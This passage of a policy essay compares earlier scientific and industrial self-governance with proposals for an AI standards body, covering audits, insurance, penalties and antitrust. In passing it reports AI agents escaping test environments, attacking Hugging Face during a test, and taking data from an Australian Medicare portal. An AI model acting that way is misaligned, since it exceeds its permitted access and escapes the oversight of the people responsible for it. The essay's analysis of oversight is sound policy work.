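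The first commenter is right about the logic, because neither the physicists nor the molecular biologists began by campaigning about a milder problem. The events of 2026 fit Loke's point about warning signs better, since an agent that breaks out of a test is a small example of the loss of control that people fear from stronger systems. Data centres illustrate the second commenter's worry, because a company could satisfy angry residents by paying for its own power supply without changing how it trains models.

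### The threat of government rules

Fear of regulation influenced the journals, the DNA companies and the nuclear operators. The physicists behind fission secrecy are the clear exception, because they wanted the government to do more. The synthetic biologists faced much the same pressure as the DNA companies but made no binding agreement, so the threat of regulation isn't enough by itself to produce one.

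AI developers faced a serious threat of federal regulation by the end of 2026. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced that summer, would require developers to undergo independent audits and report incidents. It would also allow the Secretary of Commerce to suspend work on a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk". Another bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency existed.

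Whether Congress can pass such laws is less certain. Democrats won majorities of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. To override a presidential veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. The Trump administration has asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and created a task force to challenge state AI laws.

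The threat may not lead to self-governance either, because a company that expects a law regardless of what it does may prefer to negotiate its contents. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, wants one national standard in place of differing state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) raises the question of whether the industry would accept audits or incident reporting in exchange. Such a bargain could produce real safeguards, but through legislation rather than self-governance.

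### A small field with strong rivals

Loke cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who argued that scientists now had even more reason for restraint than at the time of Asilomar but would find a voluntary consensus "far harder to achieve". His reasons were that the research community had become much larger and that commercial pressure had intensified competition.

The other cases mostly support the view that small groups reach agreement more easily than large ones. A group of 39 flu researchers paused their work, while the 300 people at the synthetic biology conference and the 100 in the Mutations Database Initiative couldn't reach a decision. But even a small group can fail if it needs everyone's consent, as the physicists learned in 1939 when one team in Paris decided to publish.

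Loke replies that the relevant community may be only the groups trying to build artificial general intelligence, not everyone who works on AI. The FRONTIER Act similarly covers only developers that use more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model. Only six companies signed the White House accord, and one of them, Nvidia, mainly sells chips.

If one defector can ruin an agreement, the agreement is much more likely to last when it has few members. Suppose each member has a 95 percent chance of keeping its word for a year, regardless of what the others do. The chance that all of them keep it is about 74 percent with six members and 21 percent with thirty.

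This answers only half of Rees's argument, because six companies can compete as fiercely as a larger number. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues that combines features of arms races and patent races. The model finds that closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous, and that spending on safety can increase the risk by encouraging companies to deploy less mature systems sooner. The leading AI developers are closely matched, and companies a little further behind could catch up during a pause.

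### Who could act as a gatekeeper?

Loke considered journals and conferences a promising way to shape norms in AI. These venues have influence over academics, but frontier developers can announce models on their own websites and sell them without publishing a paper. A gatekeeper for these companies would have to control something they need.

Chips are the obvious candidate. Vermeer found that physical things are much easier to govern than knowledge or software, and Hatz reports that several writers treat advanced chips as AI's equivalent of the uranium and plutonium needed for bombs. Nvidia is the leading maker of AI chips. A developer that lost access to Nvidia's chips would struggle to train its next model unless it had another source, as Google does with the chips it designs itself.

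But Nvidia's record on exports doesn't suggest much willingness to turn customers away. Its chief executive lobbied for months before the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let the company sell H200 chips to approved customers in China. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. Nvidia said in November that it had halted H200 shipments to China. It also announced that some overseas cloud providers would have to verify where its chips were. Nvidia can evidently impose conditions on its customers, but it did so to comply with export controls and while Congress was preparing to question its chief executive.

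Cloud providers rent out computing power, so they are better placed to notice a large training run. They also affect who gets access to chips. Chinese developers could rent restricted chips through data centres abroad until the Commerce Department addressed the loophole in November. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the largest American providers, all build AI models and have invested in other developers. They would have to police themselves, their partners or their rivals, and cutting off a rival on safety grounds could bring an antitrust suit.

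Insurers helped discipline nuclear operators because reactor owners need both a licence and insurance. In the United States a company needs no licence to train a model, so it can go without cover or choose a less demanding insurer. Greater liability would give insurers more influence. Crowell & Moring describe two bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, that would allow lawsuits over hacking by AI agents. An insurer that had to pay such claims would want to know how a company contained its agents. The insurer would have less reason to care about a catastrophe whose costs far exceeded the policy limit.

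Large customers most resemble the tuna canners and drug companies in earlier cases. Frontier developers have very high fixed costs, which gives big buyers some power over them. A bank can insist that an AI agent not leak its data, but it has little reason to ask about models it will never use, and the models that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test. Customers might take more interest if the government could suspend a model they had built their business on. Drug companies had a similar reason to want DNA suppliers to screen orders.

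### Credentialed supporters

Fermi's reluctant decision to withhold his carbon measurement was a turning point in the campaign for secrecy, and well-known biologists gave the Asilomar recommendations authority. Other eminent scientists opposed those recommendations, so Loke infers that an effort needs a few highly respected supporters but not a consensus. But the synthetic biologists' effort failed even though leaders of their field supported it. The nuclear and chemical companies relied much more on their chief executives.

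AI has respected supporters of restraint, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks. Yann LeCun, the third winner, has long rejected their warnings of catastrophe. Vermeer sees this kind of disagreement as one of the main differences between AI and genetic engineering. The DNA researchers broadly agreed that the risks were meaningful, even when they disagreed about what to do.

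Vermeer also attributes Asilomar's success partly to the narrow scope of its discussion. Human germline editing raised harder ethical questions. In 2019, some scientists called for a global moratorium on its clinical use, but other leading scientists said a moratorium was unnecessary and unhelpful. People who want to slow AI also have varied concerns, from cyberattacks to unemployment, and may find it easier to agree on one narrow precaution than on a general slowdown.

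Scientific reputation may also matter less in AI than it did in biology. A famous academic can't stop a company's training run, so a chief executive's support matters more. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman have both endorsed slower progress, but investors and competitors limit how much either can slow down alone.

### Starting an effort and making it last

An alarming event and a few respected leaders can get people to a meeting, but whether they keep their promises depends more on inspection, the penalties for cheating and what a member loses by leaving. In *We've Been Here Before*, Aidinoff and Kaiser attribute the practical difficulties of Szilard's plan partly to its lack of enforcement. This is true of 1939 but less so of 1940, when a physicist who ignored Breit's committee would have struggled to publish the paper in an American journal.

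The nuclear and chemical industries provide the best comparison, because both started self-governance programmes after a notorious accident and had lost public trust. Nuclear operators were inspected and graded, and they faced an insurer's demands if they left the programme. Chemical companies at first assessed themselves and faced no real penalty, and their programme achieved less.

By this comparison, AI is closer to the chemical industry. The White House accord has no penalties. A company that withdrew would get bad publicity and might anger the president, but it would keep its chips, its customers and its freedom to train new models.

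Support for restraint can also fade as its drawbacks grow. According to Vermeer, American officials at first persuaded academics and companies that national security justified some limits on encryption products. The agreement broke down once banks, shops and health services needed secure communication over the internet and American software companies were losing business to foreign ones.

### How AI differs from the earlier cases

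The rivalry for revenue makes cheating more tempting. In the earlier two-firm example, cheating paid only if it stayed hidden for at least seven years, because each firm valued next year's money at 90 percent of this year's. An AI company that expects the race to be decided soon may care much less about later years. If it values next year's money at only half of this year's, keeping the bargain is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, or 2 in total. Cheating undetected for one year also brings in 2, so cheating for any longer is profitable.

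Agreements among AI developers would therefore need a way to detect violations quickly. A published paper on fission was visible at once, but outsiders can take months to learn what has happened inside an AI company. *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (Associated Press, Boston 25 News) reports that an OpenAI agent took information from an Australian Medicare statistics portal on 18 June 2026. OpenAI didn't tell the government until September. The information wasn't sensitive personal data (Mayger, 2026, *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*), so there were no obvious victims to draw attention to the breach.

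Competition between states also has a different effect than it did in 1940, when it gave physicists a reason for restraint. American physicists lost some credit by withholding fission results, but doing so might have hurt Germany much more. If American companies slow their training and Chinese ones don't, the slowdown hurts the American companies and helps their rivals.

Scientists from rival states have sometimes cooperated on safety. Five Soviet scientists attended Asilomar and joined the consensus there. Governments have found cooperation harder. The Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, failed (Hatz). Boudreaux and colleagues concluded that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that rivals won't consider any AI proposal fair if it locks in one country's advantage. China would probably raise the same objection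 to a slowdown designed to preserve the American lead.

Some developers release their models' weights openly, so anyone can download, run and modify them, and nobody can withdraw them afterwards. Vermeer points to OpenPGP, open-source encryption software that the US government tried and failed to restrict. He also discusses a joint statement on AI, published by Mozilla, whose signatories consider openness the best route to safety. A developer who believes this will see an open release as a public service, so appeals to conscience are unlikely to persuade them to withhold the weights. The physicists had less trouble withholding results in 1940 because most of them had accepted that some were too dangerous to publish.

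AI also changes quickly enough to make rules obsolete. At a panel in Washington on 1 December, the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia objected to a proposed three-year ban on some state AI laws, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI," according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Private agreements are easier to revise than laws, but they can also become outdated. Suppose companies agree on precautions for every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability each year. After three years, a company could build an equally capable model with an eighth of the computation and avoid the precautions. Rules based on what a model can do would prevent this, but companies would first have to agree on how to test it.

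### Do governments turn private rules into law?

Loke noticed that after a self-governance effort, governments usually step in to develop and codify the rules. This is true of fission secrecy and Asilomar, and partly true of DNA screening, where the US government issued voluntary guidance. It is less true of the journals, the synthetic biologists and the nanotechnology companies, whose efforts left little for lawmakers to copy. In nuclear power, government regulation came before the industry's self-governance.

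Governments can add to the rules they are given. Aidinoff and Kaiser describe how Cambridge, Massachusetts, went beyond the federal rules on recombinant DNA. A citizens' review board met twice a week in the autumn of 1976, and the research might have been banned completely if the board hadn't produced rules that the city council would accept. Scientists explained their experiments, and opponents proposed alternatives. The resulting ordinance added a local biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections. Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry, so the stricter rules evidently didn't drive the research away.

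California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 January 2026, fits Loke's pattern well. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, as 16 companies had promised to do at Seoul in 2024, and the state can fine developers that don't follow their own framework. They must also report serious safety incidents. But each company still decides how much risk to accept.

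An Illinois law that took effect on the same day doesn't fit the pattern. It forbids employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against workers or job applicants. Legislators extended civil rights law to cover this use of AI, and didn't need AI developers to write rules first.

Australia plans to go further than California. On 10 November 2026 its government announced six duties for frontier developers, which Piper Alderman lists in *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The table compares these duties with what companies had already promised. The matches are my own.

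| Proposed Australian duty | Closest earlier promise by companies |
|---|---|
| Maintain security controls throughout development and use | Protect unreleased model weights (2023) |
| Identify and manage serious risks | Set limits on intolerable risk (2024) |
| Allow independent evaluation | Test models partly with outside experts (2023), hire external auditors (2026) |
| Notify the government of incidents rapidly | Share information about risks with governments (2023) |
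| Publish safety and security frameworks | Publish safety frameworks (2024) |
| Respond to updated standards and rules | None |

Five of the six duties therefore have some private precedent, though a general promise to share information is much weaker than a duty to report incidents rapidly. A new regulator would enforce the duties with "significant penalties". The government hadn't published a draft law or defined which companies the law would cover, so the final law could be quite different.

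The Australian government acted largely because it no longer thought promises were enough. In 2025 it had dropped plans for a dedicated AI law and relied on existing laws and voluntary standards. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI, data centre laws in policy pivot* reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese changed course in July 2026, before the government knew about the breach of the Medicare portal. The breach then strengthened the case for a regulator. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that a government review also recommended considering a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm.

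Laws can also weaken or limit existing rules. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a version that, in the view of the privacy group EPIC, removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) also describes a clause in the original FRONTIER Act that would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November, Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the bill, proposed letting more protective state laws stand. Under the original clause, states could not have done in those areas what Cambridge did in 1977, when it went beyond the federal rules.

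## What would an AI industry body need in order to restrain its members?

An AI industry body would need members that can't easily leave, access to models before release, auditors who don't depend on the goodwill of the companies they check, and penalties larger than the profit from a breach. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning a standards body, but its membership and penalties are reportedly still undecided. They are basing it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that polices American stockbrokers. FINRA gets its strongest powers from federal law, so a purely voluntary body would have to find substitutes for them.

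### The planned standards body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led body, funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful models before release (*A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*). Developers would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days ahead (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). If testers found major risks, the body could coordinate a slowdown (Semafor, *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported a week later that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had endorsed the idea.

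OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Most other details come from unnamed people quoted in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They said the three companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. The tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. A Chinese summary of the story by 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, lists its planned tasks:

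- support outside testing of models before release
- write rules for reporting safety and security incidents
- specify how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises
- accredit independent auditors

The working group hadn't decided whether the body would also run tests itself. The US Commerce Department already has a testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but some members of the group doubted it had enough resources.

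Google, OpenAI and Anthropic originally wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order didn't win enough support inside the Trump administration (Stan 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). 李 adds that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed it, and that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. By 4 December there was no reliable report that the Standards Authority had opened.

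### What FINRA can do

FINRA writes and enforces rules for brokers, licenses them, watches the markets for manipulation and settles disputes, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) summarises. It is a private nonprofit funded by its members' fees. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it.

| Power | FINRA | Purely voluntary body |
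|---|---|---|
| Membership | Federal law requires nearly all firms that trade securities for the public to join | A developer can decline to join, or leave |
| Rules | Bind every member, usually after SEC approval | Bind only those that agree to them |
| Examinations | Can demand records and testimony, and punish refusal | Depend on the access members grant |
| Fines | Can fine firms and individuals, who can appeal to the SEC and then the courts | Limited to what members have agreed to pay |
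| Expulsion | Ends a firm's business with the public | Costs a developer its membership badge |

A broker that FINRA expels has to stop trading for the public, but a developer expelled from a voluntary AI industry body could keep selling its models and would no longer have to follow the body's rules.

In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably couldn't expel a member firm, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI body with the power to expel members would probably need a federal agency to review its decisions too.

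An industry body with strong powers can still inspect its members poorly. Bernard Madoff ran a huge investment fraud from a brokerage that FINRA and its predecessor examined repeatedly. The fraud was in a part of the business outside FINRA's authority, but FINRA's 2009 review found that its examiners had missed opportunities to look further.

### Who has to join?

Under Hassabis's plan, participation would start out voluntary and later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States. Only the government could impose that condition, and until it did, the companies that most need restraint could stay out.

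Some major AI companies have stayed out of recent voluntary agreements. In November 2026 ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere, signed the Paris call for AI safety and security. They promised to allow some independent testing and to shut down systems that go wrong. Google and Meta had not signed, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

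Membership in FINRA's predecessor, founded in 1939, was voluntary until Congress made it compulsory in 1983. But federal law allowed members to deny outsiders the discounts they gave one another, so firms that wanted to take part in selling new securities had good reason to join. The AI equivalent might be a rule that federal agencies buy models only from members, or a law allowing cloud providers to reserve their best terms for members. Either would still need government help, but less than licensing every developer would.

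The body would also have to define "frontier model". 李 reports that the first round of evaluations would probably exclude Meta and many developers of open models, though the standards might cover them later if their models became capable enough. Excluding Meta would be hard to justify on safety grounds if its models were nearly as capable as the leaders'.

### What can inspectors see, and when?

Developers already give outsiders some access. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, gives two examples. Britain's AI Security Institute received OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its launch, found a way around its safeguards that worked for almost any request, and published the result. METR, the evaluator that later investigated the Hugging Face attack, had a month's access to unreleased models from four developers. Voluntary access can therefore produce findings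 that reflect badly on a developer.

A company that grants access to its models once can refuse the next time. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy point out in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that companies grant access one release at a time, under confidentiality agreements. They want each developer to promise money and access together for several years, so that it can't quietly withdraw either. The access would include models that the company uses internally but hasn't released. Access to unreleased models is essential because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test, and a body that inspected only finished products would have arrived too late.

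Inspectors also need enough time. David Robinson, who recently left OpenAI's safety team, told the Los Angeles Times that the time between model generations is now "measured in weeks" (*In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*, 2026). If a company released a model every eight weeks, a 30-day review would take more than half of each cycle. Inspectors also need employees to talk to them. The same article reports that three researchers said OpenAI had fired them, and that fear and unclear rules were holding back safety work.

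In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale for the depth of such checks. They define an audit as an outside party's verification of a developer's safety and security claims, using deep access to non-public information. Their four levels range from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checks that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. They recommend the lowest level as a baseline for frontier developers and the next as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. A body that adopted the scale could state how much assurance its certificate gave. For example, an auditor who had spent two weeks reading company documents couldn't claim to have ruled out deception.

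An AI body's auditors would also need to check both a company's procedures and its results, such as how often agents got out of their test environments and how quickly staff noticed. Nguyen and colleagues argue that tests of a single version go out of date quickly, so a body should certify procedures and continuous monitoring instead. This makes sense for models that change every few weeks, but the chemical industry's auditors also certified management systems, and researchers found no clear effect on accidents or emissions.

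### Who pays and accredits the auditors?

Under the White House accord, each company chooses and pays its own external auditor. Suppose an auditor earns $5 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the contract for ten years. A harsh report that loses the client would cost the auditor $50 million in fees. If it overlooks a serious fault, there may be a 1 in 10 chance that anyone finds out, and discovery may cost it $200 million in lawsuits and lost business. The expected cost of overlooking the fault is then $20 million, less than the $50 million the auditor would lose by reporting it.

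Nguyen and colleagues compare this arrangement with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the companies whose securities they rated. One remedy is for the standards body to collect a levy from all members and assign the auditors itself. An auditor could then write a harsh report without losing its next contract, provided members couldn't influence who got the work. But if members controlled the body, they could still accredit only lenient auditors.

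Nguyen and colleagues would separate three jobs. Only funders outside the industry would pay for writing the standards, developers would pay for shared testing tools, and research institutions and civil liberties groups would carry out the evaluations. This plan offers the best protection against companies writing rules to suit themselves, but it doesn't identify the outside funders. Hassabis expects industry to provide most of the funding because testing needs expensive computing power and scarce experts. The two views are compatible if writing standards costs far less than running tests, which seems likely.

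Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, prefers accounting as a model. Professional bodies set up an international accounting standards committee in 1973 and ran it as a club for about 25 years. The SEC then refused to recognise the committee's rules unless the committee changed. From 2001 the members of a new board worked full-time, gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a separate foundation. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

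A private body can become independent of its industry. But the accounting board reformed because a government agency was withholding something it wanted, and companies follow its standards largely because the law requires them to. Good accounting standards also didn't keep auditors honest. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron while earning about as much from it in consulting fees as in audit fees. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a separate board in 2002 to inspect the auditors of public companies.

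Signatories of the AI accord promised to hire auditors by 31 December, probably before the new body could accredit any. The body might then find it awkward to reject auditors that its own members were already using.

### Who sees the findings?

Publishing every test result would be reckless, because a report on a model's hacking abilities could help people misuse it. A body with early access to every leading model would also be an obvious target for spies. But if only the companies see the results, customers and voters can't tell a careful developer from a careless one.

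Nguyen and colleagues suggest publishing ratings, giving the developer confidential findings, and giving cleared officials classified details of dangerous capabilities. Public ratings would be a big advance on nuclear inspection, where the industry refused even to name its best and worst plants. FINRA offers a precedent by letting anyone look up a broker's disciplinary record on its website.

An AI industry body would need to define a serious incident and set a deadline for reporting one. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's summary of the news, cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases of agents acting outside acceptable limits, which is too many to review individually. Companies may also hide near misses if regulators or plaintiffs can use the reports against them. Piper Alderman notes that an Australian government review recommended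 exploring protections for such reports, but that the government's plan for AI developers didn't include limits on how officials could use them.

### If a member releases a model before its audit

Suppose a developer has promised not to release a model until an audit is finished, and the audit needs four more weeks. Releasing the model now would bring in an extra $50 million in profit per week, or $200 million in total. A competitor is about to launch a similar product, and the developer's managers are fairly confident that the model is safe.

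If the promise is only a pledge, the developer releases the model and apologises. Even if the bad publicity costs it $30 million, it is still $170 million ahead, and other members learn that they don't have to wait either. A stronger contract could require each member to deposit $300 million and forfeit it for an early release. The developer would then lose $100 million overall by breaking its word, while companies that intend to comply would give up little more than the use of the money. But members would have to renew the contract, and a member that expected to need an early release could decline.

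Peer inspection might reveal the plan before the release. Inspectors from other developers could warn their own chief executives, who could press the offender to wait. Nuclear operators responded to this kind of pressure, but most American utilities in the 1980s had local monopolies and didn't compete for customers. An AI developer's inspectors would come from companies that stood to gain from a delay, so it could dismiss their objections as self-interested. Elon Musk's suggestion that developers test one another's models, which Fladgate reports, has the same weakness, because rivals have a strong incentive to exaggerate small faults as well as to find real ones.

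An insurer could require a completed audit before providing cover. Suppose the policy would pay up to $1 billion and an unaudited release has a 1 in 100 chance of causing at least that much damage. Releasing without cover exposes the developer to an expected loss of $10 million, far less than the $200 million it gains. The insurer's refusal would therefore keep the model off the market only if the law or important customers required cover.

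Trout's paper on regulation by insurance, introduced in the section on nuclear inspection, reaches a similar conclusion from a broader argument. Insurers can improve safety where companies neglect risks because they couldn't pay for the full damage, face intense competition or underestimate rare disasters. All three apply to frontier AI. But Trout thinks the government would have to step in, perhaps by requiring developers to insure against catastrophes. Developers might own the insurer jointly, but he would not allow a developer to insure itself through a company it owns alone. Joint owners would have the same reason as nuclear operators to check on one another, though they would have little experience to guide them in setting premiums for catastrophes.

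A FINRA-type body could fine the developer and order it to withdraw the model. The body would easily detect the release because it would be public, but the developer might appeal. If a fine had an even chance of surviving appeal, it would need to exceed $400 million to make the early release unprofitable. Suspension from the American market would be a stronger deterrent. If it cost the developer $50 million a week, a four-week suspension would wipe out the $200 million gain, and a longer one would leave the developer with a net loss.

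Even these penalties couldn't undo the release of an open model, so the body would have to know about a release beforehand and be able to block it. Amodei wanted a federal agency with that power from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), whereas Hassabis was willing to begin with voluntary testing. Amodei's approach is clearly safer for open models.

### Capture by the leading companies

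In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to those developers writing them. Cohere competes with them, so he has an interest too, but the concern is reasonable. If three companies choose the tests, accredit the auditors and define a frontier model, they could hinder a fourth through rules that never mention competition.

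Audit costs would favour large companies even if nobody intended it. A $5 million audit is 0.01 percent of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, and 10 percent for one with $50 million. Volunteers who release an open model may have no revenue. There might also be only a few accredited auditors, and the largest companies could book them months ahead.

Supporters of the body can reply that most small developers would never come under its rules, because few companies can afford to train the most dangerous models. A levy based on revenue would also let the largest members pay for other developers' audits. These are good answers to concerns about cost, but weaker answers to concerns about influence over the rules. A company that was exempt in 2027 could reach the threshold in 2028, after its competitors had already written the rules.

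FINRA requires its public governors to outnumber those from the industry. Nguyen and colleagues also want seats for allied governments and public interest groups, and warn that the protection public governors provide can weaken as they develop their own conflicts of interest. Publishing the reasons for every threshold and letting excluded companies appeal would also help and would cost very little.

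### Could members legally agree to slow down?

A joint pause carries more antitrust risk than common tests. Courts usually weigh the benefits of a technical standard, such as a common test, against any harm to competition. Good intentions may not excuse a joint pause. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's defense that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe structures.

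Plaintiffs have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google, alleging that they agreed to improve their products more slowly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*. The plaintiffs will need to prove an agreement, but the pauses of 2026 were separate decisions as far as outsiders know. If a standards body coordinated a slowdown, as Hassabis proposed, an agreement would be much easier to prove.

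Amodei has asked the government for a narrow waiver. The Center for AI Safety suggests that the White House accord might serve as one, because its signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards. That seems optimistic, because the accord isn't a law. The Justice Department can promise not to sue, but states and private plaintiffs still could. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that wanted exemptions while lobbying for new regulations, and warned that people could see this as "moat digging".

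The securities industry solved this problem through federal supervision. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that stock exchanges could fix their members' commissions, which would normally be illegal, because the SEC had the power to review them. Congress could similarly let AI developers agree to pause when a specified danger appeared, if an agency approved each pause and its end date. The agency could refuse a pause that mainly protected the leading developers, which would address part of Ferguson's objection. Without such a law, the industry body could safely write tests and accredit auditors, but it would take a serious legal risk by coordinating a pause.

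### A public agency or an industry body?

Critics of self-regulation want public officials to make the final decision. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argued with two colleagues in 2020 for a new federal agency to supervise large digital platforms. Industry and public experts would write detailed codes together, and the agency would approve and enforce them. This would use companies' expertise without letting them decide how much risk the public should bear. Robinson calls self-policing "no substitute for hard law", and Stan reports that Bill Gates also considers self-regulation insufficient for AI.

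Supporters of industry-led standards also have serious arguments. Companies employ most of the people who know how to test these models, and can pay them more than a government agency can. Companies can also revise a test in weeks, while Congress may take years to pass a law. Gadinis argues that lawmakers often copy what companies have already built, and that the European Union's AI Act adopted much of the companies' system of internal rules, executive review and monitoring.

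His other argument is about political independence. He reads a June 2026 Supreme Court decision as giving the president control of every federal agency except the Federal Reserve. An AI regulator could then be lenient with the president's friends and harsh with his critics. But a private body would also be vulnerable to political pressure, since the government could threaten its members' government contracts or withdraw recognition of the body. It would help to divide the powers so that an independent board writes the standards, accredited auditors check compliance, and an agency or court imposes the heaviest penalties.

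The industry's plan could still be useful before Congress acts. A voluntary body could test what information auditors need, find out which incidents matter and train people to do the work, and a later regulator could take over this work. But officials might treat the body's existence as a reason not to legislate, as seems to have happened with DNA screening. Its founders could reduce that risk by publicly asking from the start for a law that makes membership compulsory. Hassabis's original proposal included such a requirement, but the version reported in September had no government oversight.
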